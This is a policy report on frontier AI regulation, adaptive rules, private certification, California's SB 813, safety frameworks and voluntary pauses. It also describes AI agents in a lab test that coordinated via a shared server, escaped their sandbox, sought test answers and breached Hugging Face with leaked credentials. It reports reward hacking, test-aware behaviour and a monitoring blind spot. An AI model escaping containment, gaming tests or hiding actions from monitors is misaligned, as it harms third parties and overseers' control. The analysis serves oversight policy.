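| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing power | At least $500 million a year from covered systems | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |

Because the FRONTIER Act's company test includes a revenue requirement, it would miss a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing. That laboratory would need no safety framework or audit, even though it could be running very capable models internally. Anthropic's proposal, as Baker Botts describe it, avoids this gap by covering developers of very large models that have either AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion.

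Compute thresholds can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030, and many of these will be unremarkable by then. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 10^25 in two years. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt harmless models but couldn't extend the rules to dangerous ones below the current threshold.

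*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common legal solution: the legislature writes a general definition, and an agency keeps a more detailed one up to date. Moran's incident bill follows this approach by having the Commerce Department designate models according to their capabilities. Capabilities are closer to the real concern than compute is, but assessing them requires reliable tests, and a developer may not know the law covers its model until training is over.

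Regulating how AI is used works well where the harm is familiar. An agency that polices lending already knows how to recognize discrimination, whatever software the bank uses. But rules of this kind can be politically fragile. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, then replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

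Rules on how AI is used do little when a model escapes during testing, because nobody has put it to use yet. It makes more sense to address catastrophic risks by regulating the few companies at the frontier, using compute as a first filter to identify them, and to leave ordinary harms to the agencies that already deal with them.

### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The president has opposed binding safety rules and prefers the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September.

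Bipartisan bills have a better chance with these numbers, but the FRONTIER Act is becoming less bipartisan. In November Trahan was rewriting it to keep stricter state laws in force, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. That version could probably pass the House, but it would be less likely to attract the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

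Time is also short. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

The National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to come first, and considers child safety and chip export controls the most likely measures to pass. Safety rules might get through as part of a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill. A major accident, or polls that frighten Republicans, could also change the president's position. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than she had been a year earlier, partly because the states have been passing their own laws. Those state laws and the EU's AI Act will probably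 remain the main binding safety rules for American frontier developers for most of 2027.

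## How can rules keep up when the technology changes faster than law?

The frontier models of 2027 will differ from the ones legislators had in mind when they wrote these laws. Adaptive regulation tries to deal with this through rules designed to change, either on a schedule or when a measurement crosses a set level. It depends on regulatory learning, in which a regulator gathers evidence on a technology and changes its rules in response.

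### How fast the models change

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months.

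If the length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months.

| Time between revisions of a rule | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | About 33,000 times | About 380 times |

Suppose a legislature revises its rules every two years and last did so when models could do one-hour tasks. By the next revision, models could do 64-hour tasks if progress followed the faster rate, or 11-hour tasks if it followed the slower one. The result depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would multiply task length by close to 300 in two years.

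The measure has serious limits. Few companies would leave a model unsupervised if it failed half the time. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hardest to read for the newest models. The trend also may not continue. Task length is a poor measure of danger too, because a model could give a terrorist crucial help in one short answer, while a week spent writing accounting software could be harmless.

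Rules do not get worse in proportion to the length of the tasks models can do. A duty to report accidents within 72 hours should still make sense in 2030, while a list of required tests may be out of date within a year. This suggests putting duties and powers in legislation and setting tests and thresholds in rules that are easier to change.

### Where learning breaks down

Regulatory learning requires the regulator to observe what is happening, interpret it, decide whether to change the rule, and enforce any new version.

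Regulators miss problems when the people who see them have little reason to report them. American drug regulators long relied on doctors to report the side effects of drugs already on sale. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, explain that this worked poorly because a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt his or her own choice of treatment, and take the trouble to file a report. An AI company that notices its model misbehaving has similar reasons not to report it, as well as a commercial one.

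Evidence is hard to interpret when it is ambiguous or when the people judging it have a stake in the answer. A model that detects a test and behaves well as a result produces misleading evidence even for an honest examiner. An agency that approved a product may be slow to see its faults. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s, critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accidents. Congress made the board independent in 1975.

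Even when the evidence is clear, officials may decide to do nothing. Some told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone re-examining old ones. Changing course can also make officials look weak, and companies may prefer a bad rule that stays the same to a change that upsets their plans.

Rules are unusually easy to enforce on models that run on a developer's own servers, because the developer can change every copy within days. A new car standard, by contrast, normally takes full effect only after old cars wear out. Enforcement is almost impossible for models whose weights have been published.

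### Rules that changed and rules that did not

McCray and colleagues use "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating a rule and make a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the review. They looked at 32 American initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found that only five qualified. Six of the others were announcements that an agency would review its rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place.

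Air pollution is their best example of success. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for major pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on particulate matter (tiny particles in the air) to inform the coming reviews.

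The evidence changed what the agency regulated as well as how strictly. Early rules covered visible smoke and the total weight of particles. Studies then linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, so the EPA moved to a standard for those under 10 micrometres across and later added one for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates implying that particulate rules produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. *Anticipation and Adaptation in Particulate Matter Policy* finds that the European Union also updated its particulate policy through scheduled reviews, and calls such long use of the method unusual.

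The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. A similar delay would be much more harmful in AI, where even the scheduled five years would span 15 doublings at the four-month rate.

A regulator can evaluate its rules without revising them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ran an active programme to measure what its past rules had achieved, and published a series of reports. When Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, looked for retrospective economic analyses of federal rules, he found only five rules that had one, all issued by this agency. But staff who spoke to McCray and colleagues knew of no case in which the agency had used its reports to adjust a rule.

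In all five successful programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another decided on the rule. McCray and colleagues found that the pressure for planned adaptation had usually come from outside the agency, often from Congress. Legislators who want AI rules to change with the evidence should therefore write the review into law, fund the research and assign the assessment to a separate body. Britain's AI safety institute is such a body, but Britain has no frontier AI law that the institute's findings could change.

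### Building revision into a rule

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University distinguish adjustments that officials choose to make from those that happen automatically. A *review date* belongs to the first kind. Officials must reconsider the rule, but it stays in force unless they act. Under a *sunset clause*, the rule instead expires unless someone renews it, as with the FRONTIER Act's 90-day emergency orders. Sunsets suit severe powers that a government might abuse, but they are riskier for basic safety duties, which could lapse because Congress was busy or deadlocked.

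A *capability trigger* applies a duty once tests show that a model can do a specified task, such as complete a network break-in without help. It could take effect in days, without a vote. But it depends on the test being accurate, and a developer that wants to avoid the duty has a reason to make its model look weak. If a law applied extra duties to models that could complete 40-hour tasks, for example, METR's current tests could not reliably show which models those were.

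Compute thresholds are easier to measure but can miss new methods. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Developers had improved these models with further training after the initial large run.

Adaptive licensing, which Oye (2016) describes in *Lessons of the Past*, lets regulators learn about a drug before it reaches everyone. The regulator approves the drug earlier than usual, but only for patients likely to gain more than they risk. It follows these patients through registries and health records, then widens or narrows the licence. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model for 1,000 vetted users and study the logs before deciding whether to allow wider use. This would probably reveal common faults,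 but a fault that appears once in ten million conversations would be easy to miss.

A *code of practice* contains detailed rules that officials or experts can rewrite without new legislation. The EU published one for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. China has used technical standards in a similar way. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a standards committee turned the country's broad 2023 rules on generative AI into exact tests. Developers need at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. These numbers are easy to check and revise, but a model can pass a fixed set of questions and still fail on others. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet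 knows how the tests will affect the quality and cost of Chinese systems.

Frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, criticized Britain's early approach for this, because it gave existing regulators non-binding guidance and left firm decisions for later. They argued that investors and entrepreneurs need predictable rules, and that an approach meant to encourage innovation might discourage it. The objection is stronger against rules that may change at any moment than against rules with a published review date, since a developer can plan for a new code every January even without knowing exactly what it will contain.

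### What sandboxes have taught regulators

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a company for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularized the idea by opening one for financial start-ups in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it. This is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it doesn't show that the regulator learned anything or wrote better rules.

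Utah provides more direct evidence, though only from one case. In 2024 the state created an AI office that can offer companies temporary relief from some rules while it studies a subject. One of its early subjects was mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. The study evidently informed the law, but nobody knows whether a law written without it would have been worse.

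Sandboxes are less suitable for frontier models. Few binding rules apply to these models, so a regulator has little to relax in exchange for information. A trial is also safe only if its failures stay inside it. A faulty banking app might cost a few hundred customers some money, but OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, Hugging Face's, during a controlled test.

### Regulatory markets

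Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules quickly, and that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make choices that belong to the public. Standards bodies don't prevent this. In American accounting, for example, industry groups supply an average of 60 to 65 percent of the comments on draft standards, according to research that Hadfield and Clark cite.

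In their model, the government sets the outcomes and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which writes detailed requirements, monitors compliance and can impose fines. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. For the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, the process would be roughly as follows:

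1. The government announces when it will license companies that test models by attacking them, and the date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. A public group of experts sets a general standard. Licensed testers must be able to give high confidence that skilled attackers cannot get significant help from a model with certain biological toxins.
3. Testing companies apply, and the experts license those whose methods meet the standard.
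4. Each developer chooses a tester, pays it and may later switch to another.
5. The experts keep re-examining the testers, make the standard more precise as they learn, and suspend or revoke licences when necessary.

This would bring private money and specialists into the first two steps of learning. Testers would compete to find cheaper and better methods and could change a test in a week. In principle, they would compete only on cost and convenience, since each would have to achieve the same public outcome.

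That works best when the government can measure the outcome. Car accidents are common enough to reveal a careless regulator within a year or two, but AI catastrophes are not. Suppose a lax regulator's clients together have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the strict one a 99.5 percent chance, so their records would probably look the same.

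The government would therefore have to judge methods, near misses and test results, as the expert group does in the bioweapons example. Hadfield and Clark accept that this requires technical expertise inside government. Under their model, the state needs fewer experts, but some must be as good as those working for the private regulators.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's version is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for injuries or property damage that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

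Ball argues that ordinary liability is a bad way to govern general-purpose technology. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and he thinks intelligence has an even wider range of uses than a telephone. Lawsuits would also leave the first AI safety standards to judges and juries without specialist knowledge, in whatever order cases arrived. They are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half the money awarded in American injury cases.

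The telephone comparison is not perfect, because a telephone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse some dangerous requests. Ball answers that the private bodies would require such safeguards before anyone was harmed. He would also keep developers liable for their own use of a model, including an escape during testing, so OpenAI could still face a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

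### Shopping for a lenient regulator

Both proposals let a company choose who checks it, so a developer might pick the most lenient regulator. Under Ball's main safeguard, if the government revokes a private regulator's licence for negligence, every developer that regulator certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

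Whether this is enough depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a strict regulator costs a developer $10 million a year and a lenient one costs $2 million, while the legal protection is worth $100 million. The lenient regulator saves the developer $8 million a year, so it is the better deal unless choosing it raises the annual chance of losing the protection by at least 8 percentage points. If regulators lose their licences only after a major disaster, few developers would put the added risk that high.

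The threat of revoking a regulator's licence is also weakest when most developers have chosen the same lax regulator. If four of the five leading developers used it, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, so officials would hesitate. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting the share of the market that one regulator may serve. This would help, but there are very few frontier developers. If two regulators divided five developers between them, a regulator that lost one client could lose a third or half of its income, which would make it hard to be strict.

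A public body could discourage developers from shopping for lenient regulators by assigning regulators to them, or by collecting fees from all developers and paying the regulators itself. It could also retest a random sample of certified models and publish the results. Assignment would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, though regulators could still compete for licences. That loss is probably worth accepting for risks that nobody can measure by counting accidents.

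### What California enacted

California's SB 813 was at first very close to Ball's idea. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the private certifiers and where Ball was a fellow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version protected anyone from claims for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This went further than Ball, who would leave reckless and grossly negligent developers liable. The committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system and put its cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

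According to the analysis, certifiers competing for business would also have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A victim could overturn that presumption with evidence. A later version of the bill, as described by the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish safety standards for auditors to use.

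The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither the presumption nor the commission. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. A completed audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

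| | Who must take part | What the developer gains | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Every company the government covers | Permission to operate | Government |
| Ball | Volunteers | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Mostly the private bodies |
| SB 813 as enacted | Volunteers | Trust, and some evidence for court | Mostly the auditors, under state criteria |

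SB 813 offers developers so little protection that they have little reason to shop around for it, or to hire an auditor at all. It also lets auditors charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A company could still prefer an auditor known for favorable assessments.

The law makes a cautious start on learning from experience. Recognised auditors must send the state an annual report summarising their methods, and the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The agency must also review its criteria "regularly", but the law sets no date, and McCray and colleagues often could not trace promises of this kind to any action. At the faster rate, task length could double four times in the 16 months between the law's signature and the deadline for the criteria. CIO Dive reports that Newsom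 signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The FRONTIER Act's compulsory verifiers would come closer to a regulatory market, but they could only recommend changes, while Hadfield and Clark's regulators could impose them.

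### Many state experiments or one national rule

Pre-emption means that national law overrides state or local law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. People usually argue about pre-emption in terms of cost, because developers dislike complying with many different laws, but it also affects how much governments can learn.

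Supporters of state laws argue that nobody yet knows which rules work. Several states can try different ones at once, and a mistake affects only part of the country. Colorado replaced its law on AI in hiring and lending after two years, while Congress was still debating its first broad AI law. The change might reflect lobbying more than evidence, but a mistaken national rule would probably have been harder to undo.

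This argument works well for rules on how AI is used. If one state requires companies to audit hiring software and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare who gets hired. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere and may follow the strictest state's rules throughout the country. If it does, every state gets roughly the same model, and researchers can't tell from the results which law made it safer.

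States can still compare procedures. When an incident falls under both California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one, officials can see whether the faster report contained enough to act on. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, when California's voluntary system should also be ready to start, which will give some idea of how many companies accept outside checks without being required to.

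A national regulator could also collect every report in one place, use secret intelligence and hire specialists whom 50 states would otherwise compete for. Ball designed his scheme so that a state could adopt it, with private bodies working across state lines, but he would prefer a federal law to avoid legal standards that vary by state. A single national rule, however, would leave no alternatives to compare it with, and Congress rarely revisits a law quickly.

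Congress could get some of both by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, as Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would, while requiring states to report incidents and audit results in a common format. Developers would still face more than one set of rules, which is a real burden for smaller companies. If Congress wants a single rule instead, it could pre-empt state laws for three years and let them return unless it renewed the pre-emption after an independent review. Blocking state laws without a national rule to replace them would be the worst choice for learning, because officials at both levels would have fewer rules to learn from and less power to demand information.

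## Can developers restrain themselves while releasing systems step by step?

Even where frontier AI laws are in force, developers make most decisions about when to train a model, when to release it and when to stop. OpenAI and some others argue that developers can use this freedom responsibly by releasing systems in steps and learning from each step, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

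### From GPT-2 to the current policy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the full version because people might use it to produce spam and disinformation. It first published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, then two larger ones while it looked for misuse. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

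In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed this caution to the company's mistaken expectation that AGI would arrive as a sudden leap. To practise for such a leap, developers would have to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it expects to make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Releasing a model shows how people misuse it, gives society time to adapt, and spreads the benefits. OpenAI's earlier post *Our approach to AI safety* also argued that people contribute more to the debate about AI once they have used it.

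Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He had worked on GPT-2's release and considered it a good example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in stages and shared what it learned. Fortune (2025) reported his concern that OpenAI's new account favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI couldn't have known in February 2019 that GPT-2 would turn out to be fairly harmless. A developer that holds back only the models it can prove dangerous will release most models whose risks nobody can measure.

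### When learning from release works

Iterative deployment makes AI safer only if early harms are small enough to recover from and somebody notices them. Those harms must also resemble later ones closely enough for developers to learn from them, and the developer must stop or change course when early harms appear.

A delay in noticing damage can be very expensive. Suppose the first model in a series causes $1 million of damage, and each later model causes ten times as much as the last unless the developer intervenes. Intervening after the fourth model instead of the second raises the total damage from $11 million to about $1.1 billion.

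The conditions hold fairly well for familiar misuse such as fraud, because millions of users will find tricks that a few hundred testers miss, and each fraud does limited damage. They hold poorly for biological weapons, where years of harmless use provide little evidence about the first successful attack, and for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, writing in a 2025 post that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

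Iterative deployment also does little to address harm that occurs before release. According to the same post, if a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI would probably test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release something the model made rather than the model itself. However, the most serious incident of 2026 happened during a supposedly secure test, which casts doubt on the assumption that secure testing is a safe alternative to release.

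OpenAI has since applied the idea inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so the company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is a good small example of the method working. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to an attack on another company.

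### Safety frameworks as the brake

A safety framework is supposed to set out when a developer should stop. It lists severe risks and sets a capability threshold for each. The developer tests models against these thresholds during training and before release. If a model reaches one, the framework requires safeguards, such as stronger protection of the weights, closer monitoring or limits on who may use the model. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed.

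According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Those leaders decide whether to release the model, and they also answer for the company's revenue. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security.

The three best-known frameworks differ in how they define the threshold and what happens when a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" and requires a review of the safeguards before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires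 a review before large-scale internal use. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to rely more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control and harmful manipulation among its risks and covers incident response and outside experts.

All three companies leave themselves room to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI's 2025 version allows weaker safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, although OpenAI promises to announce the change publicly. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic once made a firmer commitment, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*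 (2026) that the February revision dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is understandable when developers are racing each other, but it makes the frameworks weakest when the race is closest. If each developer's caution depends on the others', one careless developer could lead all of them to loosen their standards.

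GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, was the first to reach the upper threshold. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Astra may have reached the critical level for cyberattacks and that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and began releasing it two days later, limiting its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The framework permits such a release if the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI itself judged their adequacy, about two weeks after saying that it was rewriting the framework.

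### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and exploit them. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents could reach a shared server called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages.

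OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

1. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.
2. On 26 June agents doing the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert the next day led staff to the test and the message board, but they advised that the test could continue.
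3. On 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory crash. Staff discovered that agents had taken it over, rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.
4. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face and on 10 July found 14 users' passwords or access keys in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process its datasets, and copied four private code repositories.
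5. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and found its own agents' involvement on 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains that when Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI did not yet know either.

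The test encouraged cheating. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but found a way to copy it and received a reward for the copy. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing had increased during training.

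Three of the four conditions for learning held reasonably well. The damage was serious for Hugging Face but recoverable. The notes in May were informative because they showed the behaviour that the agents later used to coordinate the attack. Staff saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but they did not recognise how serious it was, and the company did not stop. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

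OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That warning would have been useful, since the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems about 30 hours after finding the 14 credentials. But the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it. A new rule for responding to severe alerts may therefore matter more than earlier warning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

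According to the report, OpenAI's safeguards for released products would also probably have made the attack much less likely. In preliminary experiments, the normal product software and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack outside their task by a factor of more than 100. If this result holds up, customers were using a much safer system than the one in the laboratory, and a policy that concentrates on release would have missed the greater danger.

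### What the companies stopped

Developers did stop some of their work in 2026, for periods ranging from days to months.

| Company | What it stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Parts of its AI training | The Hugging Face intrusion | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned runs |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
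| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | More time for safety and security work | At least six weeks |

The summer pause was partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, stayed on hold. OpenAI also shut down the research prototype and models derived from it. In August, OpenAI said that raising its security standards had caused great cost and delays in its frontier research.

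In September, another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI then asked teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software, before training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a harder route exists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production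 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company withheld a commercial product after a test rather than after an attack. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. OpenAI said the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"], according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

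Anthropic also delayed training without an incident prompting it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company would not begin pre-training its next model, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, but continued smaller experiments. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Scripps News also describes a pause in general releases, whereas Lotz and UA.News describe only a delay in training.

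Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its written pledge to pause and 11 days after its shares began trading, so a written pledge may be a poor guide to what a company will do. But the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

These decisions show more willingness to stop than a cynic would have expected, but the developers gave up fairly little of their competitive lead. If American developers lead Chinese ones by about seven months, an 11-day pause uses up 5 percent of that lead and a six-week delay about 20 percent. None of these pauses shows that a company would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

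The record on detection is much worse. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several other incidents. Anthropic did not learn that its models had broken into three organisations until it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Gemini hacked three companies in May, which Google disclosed after the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. The research laboratory Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website using tactics similar to those of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently say whose they were. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

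OpenAI did respond faster in September than in July. It paused on the day of the escape, whereas in July its agents had been back on the internet for 12 days before it traced the attack to them. Developers can evidently learn from failures, but these failures also harmed other companies that had not agreed to take part.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

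1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

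The accord improves on a policy limited to release because its first layer covers training. It might also have helped in July. If the internal team had reported the takeover of Artifactory to an independent committee, someone outside the research group could have asked why the tests were restarting two days later. But the staff would have had to recognise that the problem was serious and report it immediately.

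The accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It appoints no common auditor and sets no standard test, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different checks. The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards. An executive order issued the same day called for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days (by 28 November), but a definition alone would not oblige a company to do anything.

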